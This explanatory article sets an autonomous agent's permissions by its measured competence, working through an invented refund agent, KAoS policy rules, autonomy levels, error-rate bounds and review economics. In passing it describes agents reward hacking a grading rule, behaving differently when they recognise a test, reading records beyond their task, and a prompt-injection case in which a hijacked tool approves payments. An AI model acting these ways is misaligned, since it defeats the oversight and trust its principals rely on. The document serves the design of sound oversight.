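# Setting an Autonomous Agent's Permissions and Obligations by Its Competence

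## What it means to bound an agent by its competence

An autonomous agent is a software system or robot that chooses and carries out actions on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Examples include a rover that picks its own route across a crater and a language model that answers a shop's customers and can send them money. Anyone who puts an agent to work has to say what it may do, what it must do and how well it must do it. Bounding the agent by its competence means basing these permissions and requirements on how reliably it performs each kind of task to the required standard in the setting where it works.

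An agent's limits can be too loose or too tight. An agent with more freedom than its skill warrants does damage, and may repeat the same mistake many times before anyone notices. An agent with less freedom than it could handle leaves people doing or checking work it could have done alone. Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004), in *An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy*, compare the agent with too much freedom to a small child alone in rush-hour traffic, and the one with too little to a capable worker in shackles. They place the right setting between convenience (handing over all of the work) and comfort (keeping back whatever people do not trust the agent to do adequately). They add that people may be reluctant to delegate for reasons unrelated to the machine's competence, as when some skilled drivers keep a manual gearbox because they enjoy using it.

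In this invented example, an online shop runs a refund agent, a language model connected to the shop's order records, payment system and customer accounts. Refunds of up to $50 count as small, and a wrong one loses the shop $40 on average. Refunds above $50 and up to $500 count as large, and a wrong one loses $300 on average. The agent can also close a customer's account, which nobody can undo. Each staff review of an action costs $3. An average wrong large refund therefore costs as much as a hundred reviews, but reviewing a hundred correct refunds also costs $300 and prevents no losses.

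### Trust, and where the approach comes from

How much freedom people will give an agent depends on how far they trust it. *Toward Trustworthy Adjustable Autonomy in KAoS* (Bradshaw, Jung and colleagues, 2005) divides that trust into judgments about the agent's competence, its benevolence, and how quickly and reliably people can bring it into compliance when things go wrong. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. The refund agent might be very good at telling valid claims from false ones even though its supplier has secretly built it to favour the supplier's own customers. Its competence and benevolence also don't determine whether staff could stop it within a minute of finding out.

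Here, a policy is a set of explicit rules on an agent's conduct that people can change without changing the agent. (In planning theory, "policy" means a mapping from states to actions, but "plan" is a less confusing term for that.) Policy bears on trust in two ways. First, it lets the principal set bounds that fit its appraisal of the agent, which is a recorded judgment of the agent's competence and the evidence for it. Because the appraisal applies to a particular context, the bounds can differ between contexts. For example, the shop might allow more in an ordinary week than in the week after it rewrites its returns terms. Second, if something outside the agent enforces the rules, people can make the agent comply without relying on its cooperation.

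Benevolence is the hardest of the three to judge from a track record. A long record of correct refunds is good evidence of competence, but weaker evidence of what the agent would do if a wrong refund served some other goal. Bounds based only on the record have the same weakness, which is a reason to care about compliance even when the agent is plainly good at its job.

This way of thinking developed around KAoS, a research system for software agents that began at the aircraft maker Boeing. Bradshaw, Dutfield and colleagues (1995), in *KAoS*, presented it to a workshop on information agents as a generic architecture for aerospace applications. A second *KAoS* paper by Bradshaw, from about 1996, gave the full name as Knowledgeable Agent-oriented System and named Seattle University as Boeing's partner. The system's early policies were modest, and most governed conversations by fixing which message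 could follow which. An agent that received a request could carry it out, decline it or make a counter-offer, and the requesting agent could withdraw the request at any time. Designers set these sequences in advance, mainly for speed, and the architecture could not work them out while the agents ran.

By 2003 the project had sponsorship from NASA and from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and its policies covered much more of agents' conduct. In *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services in KAoS*, Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues call the increased intelligence of software agents "both a boon and a danger". Because an agent can work without constant supervision, it can take on tasks impractical for ordinary software, but it can also do severe damage if it is buggy or malicious. One of their example policies, from a DARPA experiment, forbade the agents of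 a particular headquarters to send unencrypted messages to anyone outside it.

The same paper distinguishes policies from norms, the other main approach to making agents obey something like social laws. Designers set norms in advance, or agents learn and adopt them through their own deliberation, and rewards and sanctions enforce them. People impose policies from outside, without needing the agents' consent or even their awareness, and can change them while the agents run. Wherever possible, policies block forbidden actions beforehand instead of punishing them afterwards. Policies seem better suited to bounds based on competence, because an agent that is bad at a task may also be bad at noticing that it is. A limit that depended on the agent's own deliberation would then be weakest where the principal most needed it.

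### What an agent can do, and what it may do

Jung and colleagues describe autonomy along two dimensions. The descriptive dimension, self-sufficiency, covers what an actor can do in a given context. The prescriptive dimension, self-direction, covers what the rules in force allow or require the actor to do. Actors include people as well as artificial agents, because some tasks need both.

The table lists the sets of actions that follow from these dimensions and shows the refund agent's position on its first morning, when the shop has not yet tested it and the courier's tracking site is down. The shop uses default deny, which means the agent may do only what the policy expressly permits.

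| Set | What belongs to it | The refund agent's first morning |
|---|---|---|
| Potential actions | Every action, by any known actor, in the vocabulary that the rules use | Look up an order, check the courier's tracking, reply to a customer, make a small refund, make a large refund, close an account, inspect a returned parcel |
| Possible actions | Potential actions that some actor could plausibly achieve in the current context | All of these except checking the tracking |
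| Performable actions | Possible actions that a given actor has the ability and resources for | Look up an order, reply, make either kind of refund, close an account |
| Permitted actions | Actions that the rules allow the actor | Look up an order, check the tracking, reply |
| Available actions | Actions both possible and permitted | Look up an order, reply |
| Obligated actions | Actions that the rules require of the actor | Reply to every refund request |

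Capability, in this scheme, combines an actor's ability, meaning its own knowledge and skill, with its resources, meaning the other assets it can draw on at the time. Obligations use up resources, so each new one reduces what else the agent can do. Some available actions can only be done jointly. For example, if a customer reports a broken lamp, a member of staff has to open the parcel before the agent can sensibly pay, and the shop has arranged the work so that neither can finish it alone.

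An agent's available actions are those that are both possible and permitted, regardless of how well the agent can perform them. A principal can therefore make an action available to an agent that cannot perform it, which can cause damage. Forbidding actions that the agent could perform well can waste its abilities. Jung and colleagues say that anyone who adjusts an agent's autonomy should aim to keep the range of permissible actions within the range that the agent is likely to achieve.

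Cutting permissions is only one way to close the gap. Jung and colleagues list four remedies for an agent that can achieve too little: remove some constraint in the environment, widen the agent's permissions, give it outside help, or relieve it of some obligations to free resources for other work. The shop might find that its agent handles refunds badly only because it must also answer every question about delivery times. The simplest fix would then be to take that duty away and leave the refund rules alone.

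The scheme is less clear about what it takes to perform an action. The refund agent can make a large refund in that the payment system will accept its instruction, even if the customer is owed nothing. But the shop cares whether the agent reliably refunds the right amount to customers who are owed it. Competence in this sense comes in degrees, whereas an action is either in a set or outside it, so somebody has to decide how much error still counts as being able to do the task. Jung and colleagues partly acknowledge this, since their definitions refer to what an actor is "deemed" capable of, which makes membership a matter of judgment. But their sets don't include an error rate or the cost of an error, and the shop will need both.

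### Four kinds of rule

KAoS has four types of policy rule. A positive authorisation, or permission, allows an action under stated conditions. A negative authorisation, or prohibition, forbids an action under stated conditions. A positive obligation, or simply an obligation, requires an action or a standard of performance. It also needs a trigger, the kind of event that creates the obligation, such as the arrival of a refund request. A negative obligation releases the agent from an obligation in a stated case.

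In *Policy-Based Governance of Complex Distributed Systems*, Bradshaw, Uszok and Montanari define a negative obligation as an exception to a requirement, or a waiver. The term is easy to misread as "must not", but it always means "need not". They also describe Rei, another policy framework, which calls this kind of rule a "dispensation", a term that is harder to misread.

Suppose the shop obliges its agent to send a written explanation whenever it refuses a refund, then adds a dispensation for customers who are already on the phone with staff. The agent no longer has to write to those customers, but it still may, because its permission to send replies stands. It would break no rule even if its letter contradicted what staff had just told the customer. If the shop wants no letter sent, it has to prohibit the agent from writing to these customers and also limit the obligation, or the agent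 will have a duty to do something forbidden.

All four kinds of rule constrain conduct without spelling out the steps of a task. Jung and colleagues defend this with a comparison from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, in which a traveller with a map copes with a disturbance better than one with only a sequence of directions. The agent can choose its own method within its bounds, and the bounds stay the same however good that method is. This helps make the approach usable with agents whose inner workings the principal did not design and cannot inspect.

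### Four levels of autonomy

A bare choice between permitting an action and forbidding it is too coarse for an agent that is usually right. A person can be involved to a greater or lesser extent, and the level of autonomy says how far. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, a study of systems that adjust their own level with experience, use four:

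- Level 0, no autonomy: a human carries out the action.
- Level 1, verified autonomy: the agent asks first, and does not attempt the action until a human approves it.
- Level 2, supervised autonomy: the agent acts on its own while a human is present and able to intervene.
- Level 3, unsupervised autonomy: no human is involved.

The levels differ most when the agent is about to make a mistake. At level 1, if a human disapproves, nothing changes. At level 2, a human who overrides the agent takes over an action already under way, so the protection depends on seeing the error in time and being able to repair it. At level 3, the action takes effect without a human check. Level 2 gives real protection for a small refund that takes an hour to leave the shop's bank, because the person watching can cancel the payment, but almost none for closing an account, because the closure is final before anyone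 sees it.

Basich and colleagues' model does not require human effort to fall as the agent's level of autonomy rises, though they reasonably expect it to. There are exceptions. Approving three requests a day is a lower level than sitting beside the agent all day in case it goes wrong, but it takes less of a person's time.

A level applies to an action in a particular situation, not to the agent as a whole. Basich and colleagues write this as a function, κ(*s*, *a*), which gives the subset of levels at which the agent may operate when taking action *a* in state *s*. The same agent can be at level 3 for looking up an order and at level 0 for closing an account, and the level for a single action can change with circumstances. Jung and colleagues had warned against ranking whole agents as more or less autonomous for a similar reason, since autonomy has several dimensions that do not reduce to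 one scale.

Ordinary rules can express the levels. Level 0 prohibits the agent from doing the task and leaves it to a person. Level 1 permits an action if a human has approved it, level 2 permits it if a human is watching, and level 3 permits it without either condition. On its first morning, the refund agent looks up orders and replies to customers at level 3, while refunds of either size and account closures stay at level 0, so staff handle them.

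## Measuring how competent the agent is in a given context

An agent's level of autonomy can differ from one action to the next, so the principal needs evidence about each kind of action rather than a single score for the whole agent. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's own account of how coding agents perform in its research, gives their success rate without human help as 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Someone who had only seen the agents monitor runs would badly overrate their ability to launch one.

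### Task classes and test cases

A task class is a group of tasks similar enough in difficulty, conditions and consequences for the principal to assess them together. The shop treats small and large refunds as two classes because a wrong large refund costs it seven and a half times as much and large claims attract more determined fraud. It could split them further by product or country, but each split leaves fewer test cases per class.

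Errors that cluster on particular tasks suggest that the class of tasks is too broad. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of test results from the non-profit METR, reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third and gives mixed results on the rest. An overall success rate near 50% describes most of those tasks poorly. A principal who could work out what the tasks the agent always fails have in common would do better to split the class in two, with one class for the agent and one for people.

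The appraisal also has to include the conditions under which it was made. For the shop, these include the model version, the agent's instructions, the tools it could use, the returns policy at the time and the languages customers wrote in. Under other conditions, the result is a guess about the agent's competence, though sometimes a reasonable one.

Test cases should come from the real setting, in the proportions in which they arrive there. To collect them, the shop has its staff keep deciding every request while the agent records what it would have paid. The sample then includes customers who paste in the wrong order number or want a refund for half a set of plates. If staff invented the cases, the sample would include only difficulties they had thought of.

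The shop uses some early requests to improve the agent's instructions and then leaves them out of the count. METR similarly adjusts its set-up on a small development set, then runs a separate, larger test set. Anyone who keeps adjusting an agent and retesting it on the same cases until it passes will learn mainly that it can handle those cases.

It's important to fix what counts as an error before looking at the results, since it is tempting to excuse a near miss afterwards. Here a proposed refund is wrong if the shop owed the customer nothing or owed a different amount, and two members of staff who have not seen the agent's answer decide what the shop owed. The shop counts wrongful refusals separately, because they have a different cost. (Basich and colleagues define competence through human feedback instead, which is easier to collect but is only as good as the people giving it.)

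A careless definition can also reward the wrong behaviour. If the shop graded its agent on how few customers complained, the agent could get a perfect score by paying everybody. METR's reviewers look for "reward hacks", a version of this problem in which an agent passes without doing the task as intended, and re-score the runs where they find one.

### From test results to an upper bound

In the shop's trial, the agent proposes 400 small refunds, of which 4 are wrong, and 60 large refunds, of which none are wrong. The observed error rates are 1% and 0%. These rates could be low by luck, and 60 correct refunds don't show that the agent never makes a mistake. The shop therefore reports a one-sided 95% upper bound next to each rate. If the true error rate were above the bound, a sample with so few errors would occur less than one time in twenty.

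The bound is easiest to derive when there are no errors. Suppose the agent errs on a fraction *p* of cases, independently. The chance that it gets *n* cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The bound is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, and therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For 60 cases this gives 4.9%. Taking logarithms leads to a shortcut. The equation becomes *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and the right-hand side is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 60 cases it gives 5%, which is close enough for most purposes, and it makes plain that halving the bound takes twice as many clean cases. (How many would justify more autonomy depends on what a mistake costs.)

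When the sample contains some errors, the bound is defined the same way but has to be computed numerically. For small refunds, it is the error rate at which the chance of seeing four or fewer errors in 400 cases is 5%. That rate is about 2.3%.

| Task class | Cases | Errors | Observed error rate | One-sided 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small refunds | 400 | 4 | 1% | 2.3% |
| Large refunds | 60 | 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
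| Account closures | 0 | – | – | 100% |

The bound for large refunds, which had no errors, is twice as high as the bound for small refunds, which had four, because the shop has seen far fewer large ones. Pooling the two classes would give 4 errors in 460 and a bound of about 2%, lower than either class gets alone. That figure would mostly describe small refunds and would be a bad guide to large ones, where mistakes are expensive. Splitting the classes too finely raises the bounds. If the shop divided its 60 large refunds into three groups of 20, the bound for each group would be 13.9%.

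Many people calculate such ranges with a normal approximation, the "plus or minus" of opinion polls, which relies on the central limit theorem. It works badly here. For large refunds it gives a range of zero width, as if 60 successes proved that the agent never makes mistakes, and for small refunds it puts the upper bound at 1.8%. *Position* (2025), a paper on the statistics of testing language models, used simulations to check how often different intervals contain the true value, and found that the normal approximation fails on small samples. It recommends Wilson score or Bayesian intervals. For the shop's large refunds, these give upper bounds of 4.3% and 4.8% respectively, where the Bayesian figure assumes that every error rate was equally likely beforehand. The table uses the Clopper–Pearson or "exact" method, which is slightly more cautious. That seems the right direction to err in when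 the result will decide who handles money.

All of these methods assume independent cases. If 40 of the 60 large refunds concerned one faulty batch of lamps, the agent may have needed to get only one judgment right for all 40, and the effective sample is much smaller than 60. Repeating a case doesn't add an independent one either. METR runs each task six times, which helps measure how consistent an agent is on that task but doesn't show how it would do on tasks outside the suite. A 95% bound can also be wrong one time in twenty, so if a principal has twenty task classes, one of the bounds may well be too low.

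### Jobs with many steps

A low error rate per step can still produce a high error rate per job. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 99% of the time, the whole job succeeds 0.99²⁰ of the time, or about 82%. For the job to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

Uncertainty about the error rate also grows over the steps of a job. Suppose the shop had tested one step as thoroughly as it tested small refunds, with an observed error rate of 1% and an upper bound of 2.3%, and every other step had the same true error rate. The job would succeed 82% of the time if that rate were 1%, but only 63% of the time if it were 2.3%.

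Errors compound only when the steps depend on each other. Twenty separate refunds also have an 82% chance of all being right, but a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. METR makes the same distinction when it defines a task. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem, as a long task.

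The multiplication also assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Agents sometimes notice a failed step and try again, which makes the result better than the formula's estimate. They can also misread the job at the start and carry the misreading through every later step, a problem that tests of individual steps would miss. The formula is useful as a warning, but the principal should test whole jobs wherever it can.

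### Competence at a stated reliability

How competent an agent appears depends on how reliable the principal needs it to be. METR, for example, reports an agent's time horizon at two levels of reliability. It estimates how long a human expert takes over each of more than a hundred software tasks, mostly by paying people to do them. For each AI agent, it then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance. Both measure the difficulty of the tasks, not how long an agent can work alone, which is a common misreading that METR corrects on its page.

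Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values that METR's data file held on 6 October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
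| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% shortens the time horizon by a factor of roughly four to ten. It can also change which model looks better. Claude Opus 4.6 is well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50% and behind it at 80%, although their uncertainty intervals overlap too much for either ordering to be reliable.

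METR warns that its suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which include the top figure in the table. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs some tasks a model can do and some it can't to bracket the model's ability, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved some of the hardest. The shop had the same problem, since sixty clean refunds gave it little evidence of where failures would start. Lee also quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

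The times humans take to complete the tasks are another source of error. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating those times as uncertain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the estimated speed of progress hardly changed.

Neither column is strict enough for a shop that wants 99% of its refunds to be right. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. METR answers that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, that these would have to be very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. The rule of three shows why the sample must be large, since it takes about 300 runs without a failure to put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate.

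If success falls off smoothly with the logarithm of human time, as METR's method assumes, the early Claude Mythos Preview's two horizons imply a 99% horizon of between three and four minutes. But this estimate is far outside the measured range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without the assumption of a smooth decline, and found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then get steadily harder. The estimate falls in the range where human time predicts difficulty least well, which is another reason to distrust it. A principal who needs a 99% success rate has to measure it on its own tasks.

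### Whether an agent can judge its own competence

Testing is slow, but asking a language model agent how likely it is to succeed is a poor substitute. The agents are overconfident in nearly every experiment, and their estimates are only slightly better than chance at separating the tasks they will get right from those they will get wrong.

An agent's estimates of its own chance of success can fail in calibration or in discrimination. Estimates are well calibrated if they match actual success rates, so that tasks given a 70% chance succeed about 70% of the time. They discriminate well if successes get higher estimates than failures. Researchers usually measure discrimination with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

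*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents predict success on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set that requires changes across several files. For each task, a second agent built on the same model as the first estimated the chance of success before the work began, at three points during it and after it was finished. When judging finished work, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate, but the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% against a true rate of 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% against 27%.

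Seeing more of the work did not help the models much to predict whether they would succeed. AUROC was slightly higher for estimates made before the work (0.62, 0.53 and 0.64 for the three models) than after it (0.58, 0.51 and 0.55), though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. One likely explanation is that finished, plausible-looking code is reassuring whether or not it works. Confidence fell during the work, and three-quarters of the way through, Claude's average estimate had dropped to 17%, below its true success rate. But confidence fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, so a principal could not have used the drop to decide when to step in.

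Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the work was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, it only lowered all the estimates by a similar amount. Kaddour and colleagues got much better calibration for that model by statistically correcting its ordinary estimates against the known results. This correction is of limited help because it requires the results of a test like the shop's, from which the error rate is already known. Consulting several models did not solve the problem either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases.

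Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested how overconfidence affects decisions. They offered each model a series of nine contracts to write a piece of code, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They chose contracts so that the model could do about half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Models saw the results of earlier contracts before deciding on the next. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made roughly nothing. Even the models that became more selective still predicted success more than half the time, although they had failed half the contracts whose results they had seen. The models' choices were sensible given their estimates, so their poor decisions came from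 overconfident estimates.

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models multi-step programming tasks and asked for a new estimate after each tool call. Most models' estimates didn't improve as they became familiar with a task, though the researchers had expected them to. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident. Models that reason at length before answering did no better than the others.

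These models are no longer the newest, and Barkan and colleagues found that overconfidence on short tasks shrank from one Claude model to the next. Later evidence suggests that overconfidence has decreased but not disappeared. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success at command-line tasks from the description alone. GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, overestimated itself by 13 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B did so by 38. On a harder set of tasks, the gaps widened to 15 and 41 points because the models lowered their predictions by less than their performance fell. This is a problem for a principal, who most needs a warning when the work gets harder.

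Some researchers are trying to train agents to better estimate their chances of success. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) sets the target as *c*ₜ ≈ *P*(*Y* = 1 | *h*ₜ). The confidence *c* reported at step *t* should match the probability that the whole task succeeds (*Y* = 1), given everything that has happened so far (*h*). Eventual success is a better target than the correctness of the current step, since many routes can lead to a good result. The paper also cautions that a single pooled score can be high for reasons other than foresight. An agent might score well just by being less confident on hard tasks, without any idea which of them it would fail.

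For now, a principal would do best to treat an agent's self-estimate as one more feature of a case and test how useful it is. The shop could group the refunds on which its agent reports high confidence, count the errors among them and calculate a bound in the usual way. With only four errors in 400 cases, the shop doesn't yet have enough failures to tell whether the agent's confidence predicts its accuracy.

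### What spoils an appraisal

An upper bound allows for bad luck in drawing the sample, but not for the possibility that conditions have changed since then. If the shop rewrites its returns terms or a new kind of fraud spreads, the 2.3% is still correct for the old conditions but may be badly wrong for the new ones. Writing the conditions down lets staff see which change has put the appraisal out of date.

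A new model version is a change of this kind, even when the supplier calls it an upgrade. Upgrades often do improve performance. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. But in METR's figures GPT-5.4 has slightly shorter horizons than GPT-5.2, though the difference is well within the margin of error, and a model can improve on average while getting worse at the one class of task a principal cares about. The surrounding software matters too. When METR (2026) changed its tasks and testing infrastructure, the horizons of models it had already measured shifted. The shop should therefore keep a set of test cases that it never uses to adjust the agent, and rerun them after any change to the model, the instructions or the tools.

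Tests that are easier than the real work do more lasting damage, because their results mislead even when nothing changes. METR acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria that a computer can check, and that its agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the work as a whole. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes other differences that METR has listed, including that no task involves dealing with other agents, few require care with a limited resource, and few are punishing. A refund request can have all of these features, including another agent, the customer, who wants something and may be lying.

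In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates the size of the gap. Using figures Google and OpenAI have released about their own work, he calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. The comparison is rough because the benchmark estimates are projected from a general index of capability, and METR's human times come from people new to the task, whereas an expert on the project might be up to ten times faster. Part of the gap therefore comes from using different people's times to measure task length, but even a tenfold difference would not account for all of it.

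METR has since tried to make its tests more like real work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents a new round of evaluations. These include much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. When models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A principal should be slow to assume that an agent that does well on work a computer can check will do as well on work that only a person can judge.

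Finally, a language model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Invented customers tend to have tidy order histories and never write back to argue, which a capable model could notice. A good result would then show only how the agent behaves under test, and a larger sample wouldn't help because every extra case would have the same flaw. The shop's trial is less exposed to this problem than most because the requests are real and arrive in the ordinary way. The shop can reduce the risk further by giving the agent the usual confirmation after each proposed payment, so that the trial looks the same as live work to the agent. The error rate still wouldn't show whether an agent that handled refunds well also overstepped its task, for example by reading customer records it didn't need.

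## Deciding which actions the agent may take alone

Once a principal has an upper bound on the agent's error rate for each task class, it can decide which actions a person should check. A check is worthwhile only if it prevents losses larger than its cost. The decision therefore depends on how often the agent is wrong, how many of its errors reviewers catch, and how much each check and each error costs.

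### The break-even rule

Suppose the agent gets a fraction *p* of its cases wrong and each error costs *L*. A review costs *c*, and reviewers catch a share *d* of the errors. If the agent acts alone, errors cost *pL* per case on average. With review, the principal pays *c* on every case and still loses *L* on each error that reviewers miss, which comes to *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Acting alone is cheaper when

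*pL* < *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*, and therefore when *p* < *c*/(*dL*).

For the shop's large refunds, the break-even error rate is $3/$300, or 1%, if reviewers catch every error. If they catch 80%, it rises to 1.25%. For small refunds with perfect review it is $3/$40, or 7.5%. The shop compares these rates with the upper bounds from its trial:

| Task class | Upper bound on error rate | Break-even rate, perfect review | Expected loss per case at the bound | Cost of review | Decision |
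|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small refunds | 2.3% | 7.5% | $0.92 | $3 | The agent pays alone |
| Large refunds | 4.9% | 1% | $14.70 | $3 | A human approves first |

If the shop had used the observed error rates, it would have let large refunds through unreviewed too, because the agent made no mistakes in 60 cases. Using the bound costs the shop $3 per large refund until the agent has handled about 300 cases without a mistake, which lowers the bound to 1%.

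The worse the reviewers are, the higher the error rate at which the rule lets the agent act alone. The agent is no safer, but review catches fewer errors for the same money. If reviewers caught almost nothing, the rule would favour acting alone at nearly any error rate. The shop would then do better to give the work back to staff or stop offering the service, but the rule only compares acting alone with acting after review. It also assumes that reviewers never turn a right answer into a wrong one. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) point out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that reviewers might do this if the material is too complex for them to follow.

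Recent work on agents uses similar rules. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) adds up costs over a whole job. A decision sent to a human costs more than one the agent makes alone, but each error the agent makes alone adds a penalty. For any one kind of decision, sending it to a human is worthwhile when the agent's error rate times the penalty exceeds the extra cost. This is the same as the shop's rule when review is perfect.

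*Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) compares an agent with a chat assistant rather than with a reviewer. If the agent takes more time and causes more friction, it has to be more reliable than the assistant by a margin equal to that extra burden divided by the harm from a failure. More harmful failures therefore shrink the required margin and make the agent easier to justify. High stakes favour whichever arrangement makes fewer errors. For the shop's large refunds, that is the arrangement with a reviewer.

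The same paper calculates a threshold for each task as well as for the average task, which matters when costs vary within a class. A wrong large refund costs the shop $300 on average, but the break-even rate would be 0.6% for one that cost $500 and 5% for one that cost $60. The shop could move the line between small and large refunds, but it would then have to check that it had enough test cases on each side.

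Some principals can't quantify the harm an error would do. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) proposes that they instead minimise how often the agent asks for support, while limiting how often it acts alone when support would have improved its output. The best strategy is then for the agent to ask only when the value of support exceeds a threshold. A case that the agent and the reviewer would both get wrong isn't worth sending to the reviewer, however doubtful it is.

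### Why small losses need a cap

The break-even rule uses averages, which are a poor guide when one flaw can affect thousands of cases. If the agent misreads a new clause in the returns terms, it may make the same mistake with every customer the clause covers. Over 2,000 small refunds, a 2.3% error rate means 46 wrong refunds and a loss of $1,840. A flaw that made all 2,000 wrong would cost $80,000.

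Reviewing all 2,000 refunds would cost $6,000, a lot to guard against a flaw that may never appear. A cheaper option is a cumulative cap, under which the agent pays small refunds alone until it reaches the cap, then stops until a person has checked a sample of the recent ones. To set the cap, the shop divides the largest loss it would accept from an undetected flaw by the cost of one error. If it would accept a $4,000 loss and each error costs $40, it would stop the agent after every 100 small refunds.

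A shop that limits each payment its agent may make alone also needs to cap the total for each order and each customer. Otherwise, the agent could issue ten $50 refunds on one order, adding up to the $500 that would have needed approval as a single payment.

Caps also protect against people who try to manipulate the agent. An error rate measured on ordinary requests is a poor guide to what happens when a customer hides instructions in a message, an attack known as prompt injection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an invented purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and, through it, changes contracts and approves payments, which even excellent purchasing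 skills would not have prevented.

Lenny Zeltser's *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide to setting limits on security agents, recommends two options for agents that read untrusted content such as inbound email. Either a human approves any action whose mistakes would do serious harm or be hard to reverse, or the agent gets tighter limits on what it can reach, change or spend. The refund agent reads messages from strangers, so letting it pay small refunds alone is defensible only because the cap limits how much a successful attacker could take.

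### Losses that no test can justify

As *L* grows, the break-even rate falls towards zero, and testing whether the agent meets it becomes impractical. If a review costs $3 and an error would cost $3 million, the agent may act alone only if it errs less than once in a million cases. By the rule of three, showing that would take about three million cases without a mistake. If the error would also bankrupt the principal, comparing average costs is the wrong way to decide, because a bankrupt principal can't benefit from what it saved on reviews.

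For such actions the principal should require approval every time or prohibit the agent from acting, whatever its measured competence. Approval still leaves an expected loss of *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. If reviewers catch 80% of catastrophic errors, they miss the other 20%. Requiring approval therefore suits actions where the principal could survive the loss and a reviewer can recognise a mistake. Prohibition is better when even one error would be too many, or when the agent doesn't need to perform the action. The shop prohibits its agent from closing accounts. Staff can already close them, so the prohibition causes the shop little inconvenience.

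Requiring approval for every irreversible action is too broad a rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has an agent turn to a human if its chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. Its examples of irreversible actions include sending emails and making purchases. If the rule were applied strictly, every reply and every refund would go to a human, and the spending limit would make no difference to purchases. Zeltser's guide instead bases the decision on weighing how much damage a wrong action could do against whether someone can undo it faster than the damage spreads. A small refund made by mistake may be impossible to recover, but it costs about $40 and the loss doesn't grow.

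Replies need care because they can commit the shop to spending money. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, notes that under the law of agency a business bears the cost if its agent agrees to a bad price or invents a discount. A message promising a customer $400 could therefore cost the shop as much as paying it. The shop should let the agent promise only amounts the agent could pay without approval.

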